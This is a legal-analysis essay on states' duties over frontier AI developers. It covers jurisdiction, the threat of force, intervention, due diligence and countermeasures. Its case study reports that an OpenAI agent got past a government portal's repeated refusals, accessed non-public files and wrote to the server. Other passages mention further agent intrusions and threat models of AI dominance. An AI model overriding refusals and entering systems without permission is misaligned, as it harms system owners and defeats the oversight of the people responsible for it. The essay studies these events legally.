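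Verfassungsblog's *States' Extraterritorial Jurisdiction for Climate-Related Impacts* (2024) criticises the European Court's decision for leaving a gap in human rights protection, and contrasts it with the positions of the Inter-American Court and the UN Committee on the Rights of the Child. The Court's concern would apply fully to superintelligence, because if a risk of human extinction creates jurisdiction, every person on Earth has the same claim against State A. Patients in a hospital that L's system had attacked would be a much smaller group, but they would still have to show that State A had jurisdiction over them.

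The United States takes the narrowest view. Under Article 2 of the Covenant, a state must ensure the rights of everyone "within its territory and subject to its jurisdiction". The United States reads this as requiring a person to meet both conditions, so people in Kenya would have no claim against it under the Covenant over what an American company does. The UN Human Rights Committee's *Concluding observations on the fifth periodic report of the United States* (2023) notes with regret that the country maintains this position despite contrary rulings by the Committee and the ICJ.

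The American reading is probably wrong. In 2004 the ICJ held that the Covenant also applies when a state exercises jurisdiction outside its own territory. But that opinion concerned Israel's conduct in territory it occupied, where Israeli authorities had direct power over the inhabitants. A government that fails to regulate a company at home has no such power over the people abroad whom the company might harm. State B therefore could not establish its claim just by showing that the American reading is wrong.

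### Which treaties bind the United States and China

Neither country has accepted all of the treaties that L's critics would want to use.

| Treaty | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Covenant on Civil and Political Rights | Party since 1992 | Signed in 1998, not ratified |
| Convention on the Rights of the Child | Signed in 1995, not ratified | Party since 1992 |
| American Convention on Human Rights | Signed in 1977, not ratified | Cannot join |
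| European Convention on Human Rights | Cannot join | Cannot join |

The United States must therefore protect the lives of people on its territory under the Covenant, but those people would have trouble enforcing this duty. The United States has not joined the protocol that lets individuals complain to the Human Rights Committee. When it ratified the Covenant, it also declared that the main provisions were not self-executing, so American courts do not apply them directly without further legislation. It has accepted that other states may bring complaints to the Committee, but states have historically not used this procedure, which leads to conciliation rather than a binding judgment.

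China has no treaty duty under the Covenant to protect life on the mainland. But the Convention on the Rights of the Child gives every child a right to life and obliges China to ensure children's survival as far as possible. A disaster that killed everyone would kill children, so China does have a treaty duty to protect people from such a danger. The committee that monitors the convention adopted the Inter-American Court's broad test of jurisdiction in 2021, when it decided a climate complaint by Greta Thunberg and other children. China has not accepted the committee's complaints procedure either.

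Druzin and colleagues argue that the right to life is also customary law, because states recognise it universally. If so, it binds both countries whichever treaties they have ratified. Their argument is safe for the ban on arbitrary killing. It is less certain that custom includes a detailed duty to license and supervise dangerous businesses, because the general comment and the European judgments interpret treaties rather than custom. The European judgments have most force in countries such as Britain, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters, and France, where the AI developer Mistral is based.

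### What State A owes, and to whom

If State A is a party to the Covenant, it probably owes its own population a duty to assess and regulate L's most dangerous work. A court could start from more ordinary dangers that governments already regard as foreseeable, such as a model that helps someone make a pathogen or shut down a hospital, without accepting that superintelligence could kill everyone. State A would then need binding rules for L and officials able to enforce them. The further a rule went beyond these dangers to address a loss of control that nobody has yet seen, the more freedom State A would have to choose a different rule.

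Whether State A owes any duty to people in State B is contested. Their claim would probably succeed under the Inter-American Court's approach if they could prove a sufficiently direct risk, and would probably fail under the European Court's. State B could also complain that State A is failing to protect its own residents, because each party to the Covenant owes its obligations to all the others. State B would not then have to show that anyone abroad is within State A's jurisdiction. If State A responded by making L's systems safe enough for people living near the data centres, most of the same safeguards would also protect State B's population.

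The right to life does not clearly oblige State A to stop L from building superintelligence. In Öneryıldız, Budayeva and Cannavacciuolo, the Court found the governments at fault because they knew of a danger and did too little about it, but it did not order any of them to prohibit a lawful industry.

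## Whether seeking AI dominance is a threat of force or unlawful intervention

State B's complaints so far have been about systems that fail, escape or fall into the wrong hands, but it might be just as worried about a system that works as intended. If Company L built a superintelligence that did exactly what State A's generals wanted, State A might be able to impose its terms on every other country.

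In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, write that a state that built and controlled a highly capable AI would pose "a direct threat to the survival of its peers". They fear a "strategic monopoly", in which one state could cancel out its rivals' nuclear deterrents, for instance by locating every hidden submarine and mobile missile launcher. They compare sole possession of superintelligence to the conquistadors' advantage over the Aztecs.

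Hendrycks and his co-authors make this argument about strategy without basing it on international law. But a lawyer for State B would notice the word "threat", because the UN Charter forbids threats of force.

### What Article 2(4) forbids

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids members to threaten or use force against another state's "territorial integrity or political independence", or in any other way that conflicts with the UN's purposes. Customary law contains the same ban. The main exceptions are self-defence against an armed attack and action by the Security Council.

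Force here means armed force, so a tariff does not count, however severe. *Artificial Intelligence and the Prohibition on the Use of Force* (Buchan, 2026) explains that any weapon can qualify, including an AI-enabled one, if it has the necessary effects. For example, a state uses force if it attacks another country's air traffic control with AI and causes aircraft to crash. A growing number of states would also count cyberattacks that cause no physical damage as force, if their effects are comparable to those of a conventional attack.

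Buchan discusses systems that one state deploys against or within another. When L trains a model in State A, nothing crashes or explodes in State B, so State B cannot call the training a use of force. It would have to argue that the training is a threat of force.

Under Article 2(4), a state threatens force when it signals, by words or conduct, that it is ready to use force. A capability that frightens neighbouring states is not enough, even if it would be called a threat in ordinary English.

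### Possession and deterrence

The International Court of Justice (1996) explained in its nuclear weapons opinion that signalling a readiness to use force is unlawful if using force in that way would be unlawful. The Court's examples were threatening force to take territory from another state, or to make it follow or abandon certain political or economic paths. By contrast, State A could lawfully announce that it would use AI-guided missiles to repel an invasion, as long as the response would be necessary and proportionate.

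Some states argued that merely possessing nuclear weapons was an unlawful threat. The International Court of Justice accepted that possession may justify inferring that a state is prepared to use the weapons, and that deterrence works only if the intention to use them is credible. But it did not conclude that possession was unlawful. Its answer again depended on the use the state envisaged. Deterrence would be a prohibited threat if the state meant to attack another state's territory or independence, or if even a defensive strike would necessarily be excessive.

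The opinion weakens State B's argument. Nuclear weapons are built to destroy, and the states that own them say openly when they might use them. If owning such weapons is not automatically a threat, it is hard to see how training a general-purpose model could be one.

### Manoeuvres and an oil rig

Conduct can amount to a threat of force without an explicit statement, but the threshold is fairly high. In the early 1980s the United States armed the contras, mined Nicaraguan ports and held military manoeuvres near Nicaragua's borders. Nicaragua suggested that the manoeuvres were a threat of force. In 1986 the International Court of Justice was not satisfied that they were, in the circumstances, and it did not explain what would have been enough.

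State B would also be repeating the United States' argument that Nicaragua's military build-up proved its aggressive intent. The Court refused to consider that argument in the same judgment.

In *Guyana v. Suriname* (2007), an arbitral tribunal was more willing to find a threat. Guyana had allowed the company CGX to drill for oil in an area of sea that both countries claimed. On 4 June 2000, two Surinamese gunboats approached CGX's rig and ordered it to leave within 12 hours. They warned the crew by radio that if it stayed, "the consequences will be yours", and the rig left.

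Nobody said what the consequences would be, and the Surinamese officer who gave the order later stated that he would not have used force, had no instructions to use it, and lacked suitable weapons. The tribunal still found an explicit threat that force might be used. Suriname called the operation law enforcement, which can lawfully involve force if the force is unavoidable, reasonable and necessary. The tribunal thought the operation looked more like a threat of military action, relying mainly on testimony from the people responsible for the rig.

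The award helps State B because it accepts that a threat can be unlawful even if it is vaguely worded or a bluff. But the Surinamese navy had sent armed boats to a particular rig and demanded that it leave, and State A has done nothing comparable by letting L train a model.

International Law Observer's *Guyana Suriname arbitration under the 1982 Law of the Sea Convention* calls it controversial that the tribunal, set up under a treaty on the sea, also decided a claim under the UN Charter. That objection concerns the tribunal's jurisdiction and does not undermine its account of what a threat is.

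### Three versions of State A

Suppose first that State A hosts L's commercial laboratory and says nothing about what it would do with a superintelligence. This is not a threat of force, because neither L's training runs nor its boasts about changing the world are attributable to State A. Even if State A owned L, State B could not point to any use of force that State A had signalled.

State A could threaten force without stating the threat. Before invading Ukraine in February 2022, Russia massed troops on the border and demanded that Ukraine stay out of NATO. Russian officials denied that they were threatening war, but the troops and the demands made the threat clear enough. A threat would be harder to infer from a training run for paying customers because, unlike troops at a border, it has no obvious target.

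In a second version, State A's president declares that the country will use AI to achieve permanent military superiority. State B and most of State A's friends would find this alarming. The declaration would probably still be lawful, because a state can want to be the strongest for defensive reasons. The 2002 US national security strategy, for example, stated that US forces would be strong enough to dissuade potential adversaries from trying to equal them, but it did not say that the United States would attack a country for catching up.

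Seeking "permanent" dominance could amount to a threat of force. If State A adds that it will bomb the data centres of any country that comes close to matching it, it has announced an attack on states that have not attacked it, which is a threat under the test in the nuclear weapons opinion. The same test applies to a rival that threatens to bomb L's data centres, which Hendrycks and colleagues list as a possible form of sabotage.

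In the third version, State A has a powerful system and tells State B to hand over an island, or the system will shut down State B's air defences and guide a missile attack. This is clearly a threat of force. It would still be one if State A demanded a change in State B's trade policy instead, since the Court mentioned economic paths as well as territory. State A could also be vaguer and tell State B to agree by Friday or face the consequences, with AI-controlled drones waiting off the coast. After *Guyana v. Suriname*, proving later that the drones were unarmed would not help State A.

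Whether a demand backed by AI is a threat of force depends on what the state making it threatens to do. If State A threatens to wreck State B's power stations with a cyberattack, it is threatening force. If it threatens only to cut off State B's access to AI models, Article 2(4) of the UN Charter does not apply, and State B has to rely on the ban on intervention.

Even in the third version, the wrongful act is State A's threat, which breaches Article 2(4) but does not make L's earlier training runs unlawful.

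### The two elements of unlawful intervention

Customary law also forbids states to intervene in one another's affairs. The International Court of Justice held in *Nicaragua* that a prohibited intervention must concern matters that each state may decide freely, such as its political and economic system or its foreign policy. It must also use coercion, which the Court called "the very essence" of prohibited intervention.

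The Court readily found both elements in American support for the contras. The United States intended to coerce Nicaragua over choices that were Nicaragua's to make, and it did not matter whether the United States also wanted to overthrow the government. Merely giving the contras money was intervention but not a use of force, so the ban on intervention covers some conduct that Article 2(4) does not.

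State B could easily establish the first element if State A tried to dictate State B's alliances or choice of AI supplier. Coercion, the second element, is harder to establish. According to the Cyber Policy Portal's summary, Denmark's official position is that both elements are necessary but that neither treaties nor custom define coercion. Townley (2019), in *Intervention's Idiosyncrasies*, complains that lawyers tend to portray the ban either as so strict that it would prohibit ordinary foreign policy or as too vague to mean much.

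The most obvious form of coercion is extortion, in which one state makes a demand of another and threatens harm if it refuses. In 2017 Saudi Arabia and its allies closed their borders and airspace to Qatar and issued thirteen demands, including that it shut down the television network Al Jazeera. Qatar did not comply, but the pressure could still have been coercive, because a rule that protected only the states that gave in would make little sense.

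### Influence without a demand

Suppose that by 2032 most of State B's banks and hospitals run on L's models because nothing else is nearly as good. State A has made no demands, but State B's ministers think carefully before criticising it. This is not extortion, and it could be coercion only if a state can coerce another without making a demand.

Several governments think an act can be coercive even if it comes with no demand. Their usual example is a cyber operation that changes the result of an election. The attacker asks for nothing, and may hope nobody notices, but the operation takes the decision away from the state holding the election. Australia also mentions operations against the stability of another state's financial system. Britain's attorney general suggested in 2022 that disruptive cyber operations might be coercive even when nobody can identify a particular course of action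 the victim was forced to take.

This broader idea of coercion would cover State A secretly using L's system to alter State B's vote count. It would not obviously cover the dependence of banks and hospitals on L, because State B's government still makes its own decisions, even if some of them now have worse consequences. Small countries with one dominant trading partner have long been in this position. New Zealand and Germany also say that coercion must be intentional, and L's customers may have become dependent simply because L sold them a good product.

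Persuasion is a harder case. States routinely try to influence foreign opinion, and open argument is not coercion. Some lawyers consider covert disinformation coercive if it is meant to change how people vote, but others would disagree. This disagreement would become urgent if State A had a system far better at persuasion than any human and secretly used it on State B's voters. State B could plausibly argue that its people had lost control of the decision, even though every vote was counted correctly.

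Now suppose that State A does make a demand: State B must vote with it at the United Nations or lose access to L's models. State B is entitled to decide freely how to vote, so the first element is present. It is unsettled whether the threat is coercive, but the leading precedent favours State A. Nicaragua had complained that the United States stopped giving it economic aid, cut its sugar quota by 90 per cent and then imposed a trade embargo. The International Court of Justice said that it could not regard these measures as a breach of the ban on intervention, but gave no reasons. It added that a state need not continue trading with another unless a treaty or other specific obligation requires it to.

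State B would cite the General Assembly's 1970 Friendly Relations Declaration, under which no state may use economic or political measures to coerce another into subordinating its sovereign rights. It could also cite the European Union's 2023 regulation on economic coercion, which lets the EU respond when another country uses trade or investment measures to force the EU into a policy choice. But Western governments have generally opposed attempts to treat economic pressure as unlawful intervention, and they regularly use sanctions themselves. State B's claim would be strongest if the cut-off would cause severe harm, such as by disabling hospitals that had no time to switch to another system.

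### The argument for a wider reading

The best argument for a wider reading is that a strategic monopoly would leave State B unable to resist or look for allies once State A did something hostile. Both rules normally let State B wait for a hostile act because it can still do those things afterwards. Nuclear deterrence left that possibility open, at least between nuclear powers. Under a monopoly, State A might never have to issue a threat, because other governments would guess what it wanted and comply. By the time a court could identify a demand, there might be nobody able to enforce its judgment.

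State B could find some legal support for this. Article 2(4) forbids threats against a state's political independence and any other threat inconsistent with the UN's purposes. The International Court of Justice was willing to infer a readiness to use weapons from possessing them. If State A announced that it wanted a capability no other state could resist, State B might ask a court to infer that State A was ready to use it for more than self-defence.

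State A would reply that this reading would outlaw most military research. Armed forces invest in stealth aircraft and better submarine detectors to gain an advantage over their enemies. Missile defence is a particularly close comparison, because a perfect shield would let its owner attack without fear of retaliation, and Hendrycks and colleagues include such a system among their possible superweapons. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defences by treaty. The United States withdrew in 2002 and went on to build defences that the treaty had banned. If seeking a way round a rival's deterrent were already a threat of force, the treaty would have been largely unnecessary, and withdrawing from it would not have freed the United States to build those defences.

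State B could narrow its claim to technologies that would leave every other state defenceless. That would exempt most military research, but State B would then have to prove that L's system would have this effect, when even L probably does not know. It would also have to explain why State A was threatening its rivals if those rivals were trying to build the same thing. And a powerful state could use the rule against a weaker one, much as the United States tried to use Nicaragua's military build-up against Nicaragua.

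State A has the stronger argument under current law. The concern about timing is serious, but it is a reason to negotiate limits before anyone gains such an advantage. State B could also ask State A for an assurance about how it would use its systems. The five recognised nuclear powers gave similar assurances in April 1995, when each made a statement about not using nuclear weapons against states that had renounced them under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Lawyers disagree about whether those statements are binding. An assurance from State A would be most useful if it were clearly meant to be binding and covered conduct that existing law may allow, such as cutting off a dependent country's access to L's models to win its vote.

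## A worked case: the 2026 intrusion into an Australian government system

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent entered a data portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, without permission. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps without a person directing each one. Australia was roughly in the position of State B, with OpenAI in the place of Company L and the United States in the place of State A. The harm was small, but the incident raises almost every question that a more serious one would.

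### What the agent did and who knew about it

The main official account is the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026), which Anthony Albanese gave in New York during the UN General Assembly. He said that on 18 June OpenAI's research team had used an internal model to research public spending on medicines. The portal repeatedly refused the agent's requests, but the agent got past the refusals, reached public and non-public files, and wrote files to the server.

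OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and explained that its models had entered Australian government websites "during internal training and evaluation". So OpenAI was still developing or testing the system and had no customer using it. Albanese nevertheless assumed that the research had commercial reasons. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models.

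The portal held aggregated statistics, and the government found no sign that the agent had seen anyone's medical records. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the impact "relatively minor" (Xinhua, *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable*, 2026). He also said the information was not particularly sensitive and had since become public (ABC News, *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese*, 2026). The government closed the portal and moved the data to more secure systems.

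OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a retrospective review of billions of training and evaluation runs. It told Australia on 10 September, twelve weeks after the intrusion, by emailing an address that Services Australia, the agency running the portal, keeps for tip-offs from the public. Staff there noticed the email the next day and confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The prime minister's office did not hear of the breach until nine days after the email, according to Information Age's reconstruction from documents tabled in parliament. Albanese made the breach public on 24 September, Australian time.

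It is unclear when the United States government learned of the Medicare breach, but it had earlier notice of a similar one. In July, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that develops computational tools. OpenAI took nearly a week to realise that it was responsible, and Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI by then, according to a Reuters report cited in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way* (Porcaro, 2026). On 28 July, OpenAI disclosed that its agent had breached several other services too. American officials therefore had reason to know by the end of July that OpenAI's agents were breaking into other organisations' systems, but they may have learned about the Medicare portal only when everyone else did.

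More cases emerged in September, when Reuters revealed that OpenAI agents had taken over a German website in the spring, and Anthropic reported a fourth incident involving an early version of its model Claude. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed* that OpenAI had named four Australian agencies whose systems its models had accessed. By 6 October OpenAI had confirmed access to data in at least five Australian federal and state government websites. It had also notified more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026).

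### What Australia complained about

Albanese directed his complaint at OpenAI. He told its chief executive, Sam Altman, that Australia was extremely concerned, that the company had taken far too long to report the breach, and that emailing a public mailbox was an unacceptable way to do so. He set up a taskforce to review the incident and sought advice on whether to refer it to the federal police. Marles said the taskforce would investigate whether anyone had broken Australian law.

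Australia does not appear to have accused the United States of breaching international law. *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push* (Pearlman, 2026) reports that Albanese used the breach to emphasise the need for global AI safeguards, but calling for new safeguards is different from accusing anyone of breaking an existing rule.

Governments often choose not to bring legal claims against allies, particularly over minor harm, so Australia's silence does not prove that the United States did nothing wrong. But by staying silent, Australia passed up an early chance to say what it thinks a state owes others when a company's AI agent crosses a border. Any legal claim against the United States is therefore hypothetical.

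### Whether the United States committed the intrusion

On the known facts, the agent's conduct is not attributable to the United States. OpenAI is a private company, and nothing suggests that American officials instructed it to research Australian medicine spending or controlled the work. OpenAI's defence contract does not change this. The United States also has not adopted the intrusion as its own, and President Trump's general support for the AI industry falls well short of adopting it.

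The answer depends mainly on who commissioned the task. Suppose the US health department had hired OpenAI to compare drug spending in different countries. OpenAI would then have been doing the research on US instructions, but Australia would still have to show that the intrusion was part of that work.

If the department's own staff had run the agent, the intrusion would probably be attributable to the United States, even if their orders forbade it. Under Article 7 of the Articles on State Responsibility, a state answers for its organs when they exceed their authority or disobey instructions. Nuno Marques, a researcher in law and cybersecurity, applies this rule to AI, arguing that a state that deploys an AI system for cyber operations is responsible for the reasonably foreseeable consequences, whether or not anyone intended them. His argument concerns systems that states deploy, so it does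 not make the United States responsible for what OpenAI deployed.

### Whether entering the portal violated Australia's sovereignty

If an American agency had run the agent, Australia's most obvious complaint would be that the United States had violated Australian sovereignty, which is Australia's exclusive authority over its own territory and government. Australia could not rely on the ban on intervention, because the agent was collecting information and did not coerce Australia into anything.

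Everyone accepts sovereignty as a principle on which other rules rest, but states disagree about whether it is also a rule that a state can breach by a remote cyber operation. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, written by independent experts, concludes that it is. In the experts' view, a state can breach the rule by infringing another state's territorial integrity, or by interfering with or usurping its inherently governmental functions (summarized in Tsvetelina van Benthem, *Two nodes of interaction between AI and the obligation to respect state*, EJIL: Talk!, 2026).

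States that have taken a position fall roughly into three groups.

| View | States | Result if an American agency had entered the portal |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access can be enough | France, African Union | Probably a violation |
| Sovereignty is a rule, but minor effects do not breach it | Germany, New Zealand | Probably no violation |
| There is no separate rule of sovereignty for cyberspace | United Kingdom | No violation |

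Under the African Union's 2024 common position, a state may not enter computer systems in another state's territory without authorisation, however little harm it causes. New Zealand's 2020 statement accepts that sovereignty is a rule but denies that it prohibits every unauthorised intrusion.

The United States does not fit neatly into any of the three groups. In 2016 Brian Egan, then the State Department's legal adviser, said that remote operations on computers in another state's territory do not automatically violate international law, especially if their effects are negligible. He left open the possibility that some do. Under his approach, Australia would have to show that the effects were substantial.

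It would be difficult to show that the intrusion breached Australia's sovereignty. The agent mostly read data, and states have long spied on one another without treating every act of espionage as a breach of sovereignty. It also wrote to the server, which is somewhat more intrusive, but the evidence available in September showed no wider compromise of the agency's network. The portal went offline only because the government closed it.

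The agent also did not clearly interfere with a governmental function. Services Australia publishes statistics through the portal, but the *Tallinn Manual* gives examples such as collecting taxes, holding elections and delivering social services. If the agent had stopped Medicare from paying patients' claims, Australia would have a strong case under the manual, even if no equipment was damaged.

The United States might also argue that nobody meant to enter the portal. Van Benthem asks whether the duty to respect sovereignty requires intent, and gives the example of a state's defensive AI system that interferes with another state without its operators' knowledge. The answer depends on the sovereignty rule itself. If that rule required intent, states could escape responsibility by using systems whose behaviour they could not predict. Marques's foreseeability test would avoid this and seems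 the better rule, but states have not clearly adopted it.

These questions arise only indirectly in the actual case. The rule of sovereignty binds only states, so OpenAI could not breach it. The rule still matters to a due diligence claim, because Australia would have to identify which of its rights the United States failed to protect.

### Whether the United States should have prevented it

Australia's best claim would be that the United States failed to supervise OpenAI. This claim would not require attributing OpenAI's conduct to the United States, but the United States would object that no general duty of due diligence exists in cyberspace. Even if that duty exists, Australia would have to prove that the United States had power over OpenAI, knew of the risk and failed to take reasonable care.

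American power over OpenAI is easy to establish, since the company is headquartered in San Francisco. If the agent was running in a data centre in another country, that country might have had a duty too.

Knowledge is harder to establish for the period before 18 June. The Hugging Face break-in had not yet happened, and the takeover of the German website was not public. Experts had warned for years that AI agents might behave in unintended ways, but a general warning is weaker evidence than a series of intrusions. Australia could answer that the United States hosts the leading developers and ought to have asked what their internal agents could do. Had it asked, it might have required OpenAI to restrict internet access for agents that lacked the usual safeguards, or at least to monitor them closely. OpenAI found this intrusion only by searching its records weeks later.

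The measures the United States had were poorly suited to the danger. President Trump's voluntary scheme covers models that are about to be released, but this agent was internal. The incidents that developers must report under California's SB 53 mostly involve deaths, injuries or catastrophic risks, so the breach of a statistics portal would probably not count.

Australia's argument is stronger for the weeks after the Hugging Face break-in. From late July, the United States could have asked OpenAI which other systems its agents had entered, and whether any belonged to foreign governments. OpenAI had identified the Medicare incident by 12 August, so if the United States had asked promptly, it could have warned Canberra about four weeks before the email arrived.

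The United States would reply that it did not learn about the intrusion in Australia from a report of a break-in at one company. It could also say that OpenAI's knowledge was not its own, because OpenAI is not part of the government. American officials did not watch OpenAI's training runs as closely as Albania had watched the strait in *Corfu Channel*, so it would be harder for a court to infer that they knew.

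If it turned out that OpenAI had told an American agency in August, and the agency had not warned Australia, the comparison with *Corfu Channel* would be much closer. The intrusion was over, so there was nothing left to stop, but the portal was still vulnerable, and a warning would have let Australia fix it before someone more dangerous found the weakness. Australia's position would not quite cover this situation. In its 2017 cyber strategy, Australia said that a state that knows of a wrongful act coming from its territory, and is able to end it, should take reasonable steps to do so.

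The claim would probably fail anyway because the harm was too slight. The *Tallinn Manual* limits the duty of due diligence to operations with serious adverse consequences for another state, and American lawyers would quote Marles's description of the impact to argue that it fell short of this. The environmental duty has a lower threshold, but it covers physical harm, and the intrusion caused none. Australia would have a much better case if the agent had disabled a hospital, even with the same dates and the same American conduct.

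### What the case shows about building

The breach occurred while OpenAI was training and evaluating its models. This weakens the earlier argument for State A that a training run is a purely domestic activity and affects nobody abroad until the company releases the product. A developer may let an unfinished agent use the internet, and the agent can then reach a foreign government's server. A state that regulates only the release of AI models would not address this danger.

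This does not make building the model wrongful. Australia objected to unauthorised access and late notice, and OpenAI could have avoided both while continuing to develop the same system. For example, it could have tested the agent on copies of websites or checked its activity each day. The case therefore supports a duty to regulate how companies build AI systems much more than a duty to stop companies from building them.

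The incident also provides little evidence about superintelligence. The agent was looking for figures on medicine spending and did not try to escape human control, and OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, described the weakness it found as "not super-sophisticated". The agent did pursue its task past limits it should have respected, which is a small example of the behaviour critics fear.

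The case matters more for what governments must now foresee. Since September 2026, no state that hosts a frontier developer can plausibly claim it had no reason to expect an internal agent to break into a foreign system. Jeffrey Bleich, Anthropic's international special envoy, told the Australian inquiry that some AI risks "are no longer theoretical". If another American agent breaks into a hospital network in 2027, lawyers will ask what the United States did in the meantime, and they will have many earlier incidents to cite.

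Kwon's evidence also suggests that due diligence might require a home government to make developers report AI-related cyber incidents. He agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach if OpenAI had not reported it. States that cannot detect such intrusions depend on the developer or its government to tell them. Australia is considering mandatory reporting, and both OpenAI and Anthropic told the inquiry that they would welcome it. A home government would find it hard to argue that such a rule was too burdensome when the companies had accepted it.

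But an activity can be lawful even if its danger is foreseeable. Porcaro, who teaches law at Duke University, compares advanced AI to blasting with dynamite. American law permits blasting but holds the blaster liable for damage no matter how careful he was. Porcaro proposes similar liability for AI companies in American courts, under which OpenAI could keep building its models but would have to pay for the harm they caused.

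## What other states may do if the building is wrongful, and if it is lawful

Australia complained to OpenAI about the Medicare intrusion, so it never had to decide what it was entitled to do about the United States. State B's lawful options for restraining State A depend mainly on whether State A has breached an obligation.

### What State A would owe

Suppose State A has breached its duty to prevent harm by leaving L's most dangerous training runs unsupervised. Under Article 30 of the International Law Commission's *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), State A must end the breach if it is continuing (cessation) and, if circumstances require, offer assurances that it will not happen again (non-repetition). Under Article 31, State A must also make full reparation for any injury the breach caused.

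What cessation requires depends on the breach. If State A failed to assess a training run, it must carry out the assessment, and L may resume the run if the results are good. If State A failed to regulate L, it must adopt rules and enforce them. State A would have to end L's work altogether only if the rule it broke forbade that work.

Reparation can be restitution, compensation or satisfaction, which is usually an apology or a formal acknowledgement of the breach. Restitution means restoring the situation that existed before the breach. If State A built a superintelligence in breach of a treaty ban, restitution might require it to delete the model, although L's staff would still know how to build another.

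State B would find compensation harder to obtain than it might expect. If L's system releases toxic gas in State B, State B has to show that proper supervision would have prevented the release. In 2007 the International Court of Justice (ICJ) found that Serbia had breached the Genocide Convention by failing to prevent the Srebrenica genocide. The remedy was that finding, and the Court refused to order compensation because nobody had shown that Serbia would have prevented the killings by doing its duty. A government that had ignored a dangerous laboratory could similarly argue that it could not have stopped the system from escaping.

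### Which states may complain

If L's system poisons a city in State B, State B is an injured state and can demand all of these remedies. Before that happens, L's work endangers State B no more than it endangers Kenya or Indonesia. Article 48 of the Articles on State Responsibility lets uninjured states complain too, if the obligation protects a collective interest of a group they belong to or is owed to the international community as a whole. Lawyers call the second kind obligations *erga omnes*, meaning "towards all".

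The ICJ introduced that idea in the 1970 *Barcelona Traction* case and gave the bans on aggression, genocide and slavery as examples. It has since let uninjured states bring cases. In 2012 it allowed Belgium to sue Senegal for failing to prosecute a former dictator of Chad for torture, and in 2022 it allowed The Gambia to sue Myanmar over the alleged genocide of the Rohingya. Both cases relied on treaties that the states involved had joined.

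The climate opinion of July 2025 extended the idea to customary law on the environment. Brunnée reports that the Court described states' duties to protect the climate system and other parts of the environment, including the customary duty to prevent significant cross-border harm, as owed to all states. Any state may therefore invoke them. She infers that the same holds for every duty to prevent environmental harm, including the duties to assess risks and to consult.

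If State B's claim about L relies on that environmental duty, Kenya and Indonesia can make the same claim. If State B's claim relies on a broader duty covering cyberattacks or a loss of human control, the two states would have to persuade a court to extend the climate opinion. They would have a good argument, since a danger to everyone's survival is at least as much a common concern as the climate, but the Court has not yet recognized the broader duty.

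An uninjured state can ask for cessation and assurances, but it can claim reparation only for the benefit of the injured state or of the people the obligation protects. In the *Wimbledon* case of 1923, France sought damages because a French company had borne the loss when Germany stopped the ship. Japan had lost nothing and asked only for a declaration that Germany had acted wrongly.

Much else about these obligations is unclear. Asada (2025), in *Identification and legal consequences of obligations erga omnes in international law*, asks whether one state could claim compensation after another state had sued over the same breach and sought only cessation. He also asks what an uninjured state should do with any money it wins. In a July 2026 debate on compensation, Oyarzábal (2026) agreed that these obligations raise questions of their own. On 30 July the International Law Commission added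 the topic to its programme and appointed Asada to lead the work.

### Countermeasures and their limits

If State A refuses to comply, State B may take countermeasures by suspending an obligation it owes to State A, even one unrelated to AI. It could freeze State A's assets or suspend an agreement that gives State A's airlines landing rights. Under Article 49, State B must resume performance once State A has ended the breach and made any reparation it owes.

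State B must first call on State A to comply. It must then announce its decision to take countermeasures and offer to negotiate, although it can act without that notice if it urgently needs to preserve its own rights. If State A has ended the breach and the dispute is before a court that can bind both states, State B must suspend the countermeasures.

Countermeasures must also be proportionate. In 1978 France stopped Pan Am from switching to a smaller aircraft in London on its flights from the American west coast to Paris. The United States responded by ordering a halt to Air France's flights to Los Angeles. This would probably have cost the French more than Pan Am had lost, but an arbitral tribunal did not find it clearly disproportionate because an important principle of American aviation policy was also at stake. The ICJ was stricter in the 1997 *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros* case. Hungary had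 unlawfully abandoned a joint project with Czechoslovakia to dam the Danube, and Czechoslovakia responded by diverting most of the river. The Court held this disproportionate because it deprived Hungary of its fair share of the water.

Article 51 requires countermeasures to be commensurate with the injury suffered, taking into account the gravity of the wrong and the rights in question. State A would argue that State B has suffered no injury. State B would reply that its population's survival is at stake, and it could cite the aviation case to show that proportionality involves more than comparing losses. State B would be safest choosing a moderate measure.

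A countermeasure should be reversible as far as possible. State B can reopen its airports to State A's airlines, but it cannot restore a model that it has destroyed. State B also may not use force, violate fundamental human rights or interfere with State A's diplomats. In *Guyana v. Suriname*, Suriname tried to justify sending gunboats to the oil rig as a countermeasure, and the tribunal held that countermeasures may never involve force.

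The measure must also be directed at State A. L can lose business as a result, but State B may not override rights that belong to L itself. Corn Products International, an American company, brought a claim against Mexico over a tax that Mexico defended as a countermeasure against the United States. In 2008 an arbitral tribunal rejected this defence, partly because the North American trade agreement gave investors rights of their own.

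According to the commentary in the United Nations volume, State B acts at its own risk if it decides for itself that State A is in breach. This risk is considerable for AI because lawyers dispute whether any of the candidate rules applies to L's work.

The law is unsettled on whether an uninjured state may take countermeasures. In 2000 the Commission provisionally accepted that such a state could, but a few influential governments objected strongly. Article 54 of the final text preserves the right of uninjured states to take "lawful measures" but leaves open whether these include countermeasures. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Western governments froze roughly $300 billion of its central bank's reserves, and lawyers still disagree about the legal basis for the freeze. Asada's new project may not settle the question, because his proposal recommended leaving it out as too political.

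This gap matters most before an accident, when it may be hard for any state to show that it is injured. State B could argue that State A owes it individually a duty not to endanger State B's population. That argument is stronger for a chemical plant near the border than for an AI system that threatens every country equally.

A treaty could solve the problem. Asada points out that under the Articles a breach of a disarmament treaty injures all the other parties, because each disarms only on condition that the rest do. A treaty banning superintelligence would probably work the same way. If State A broke it, every other party could take countermeasures at once.

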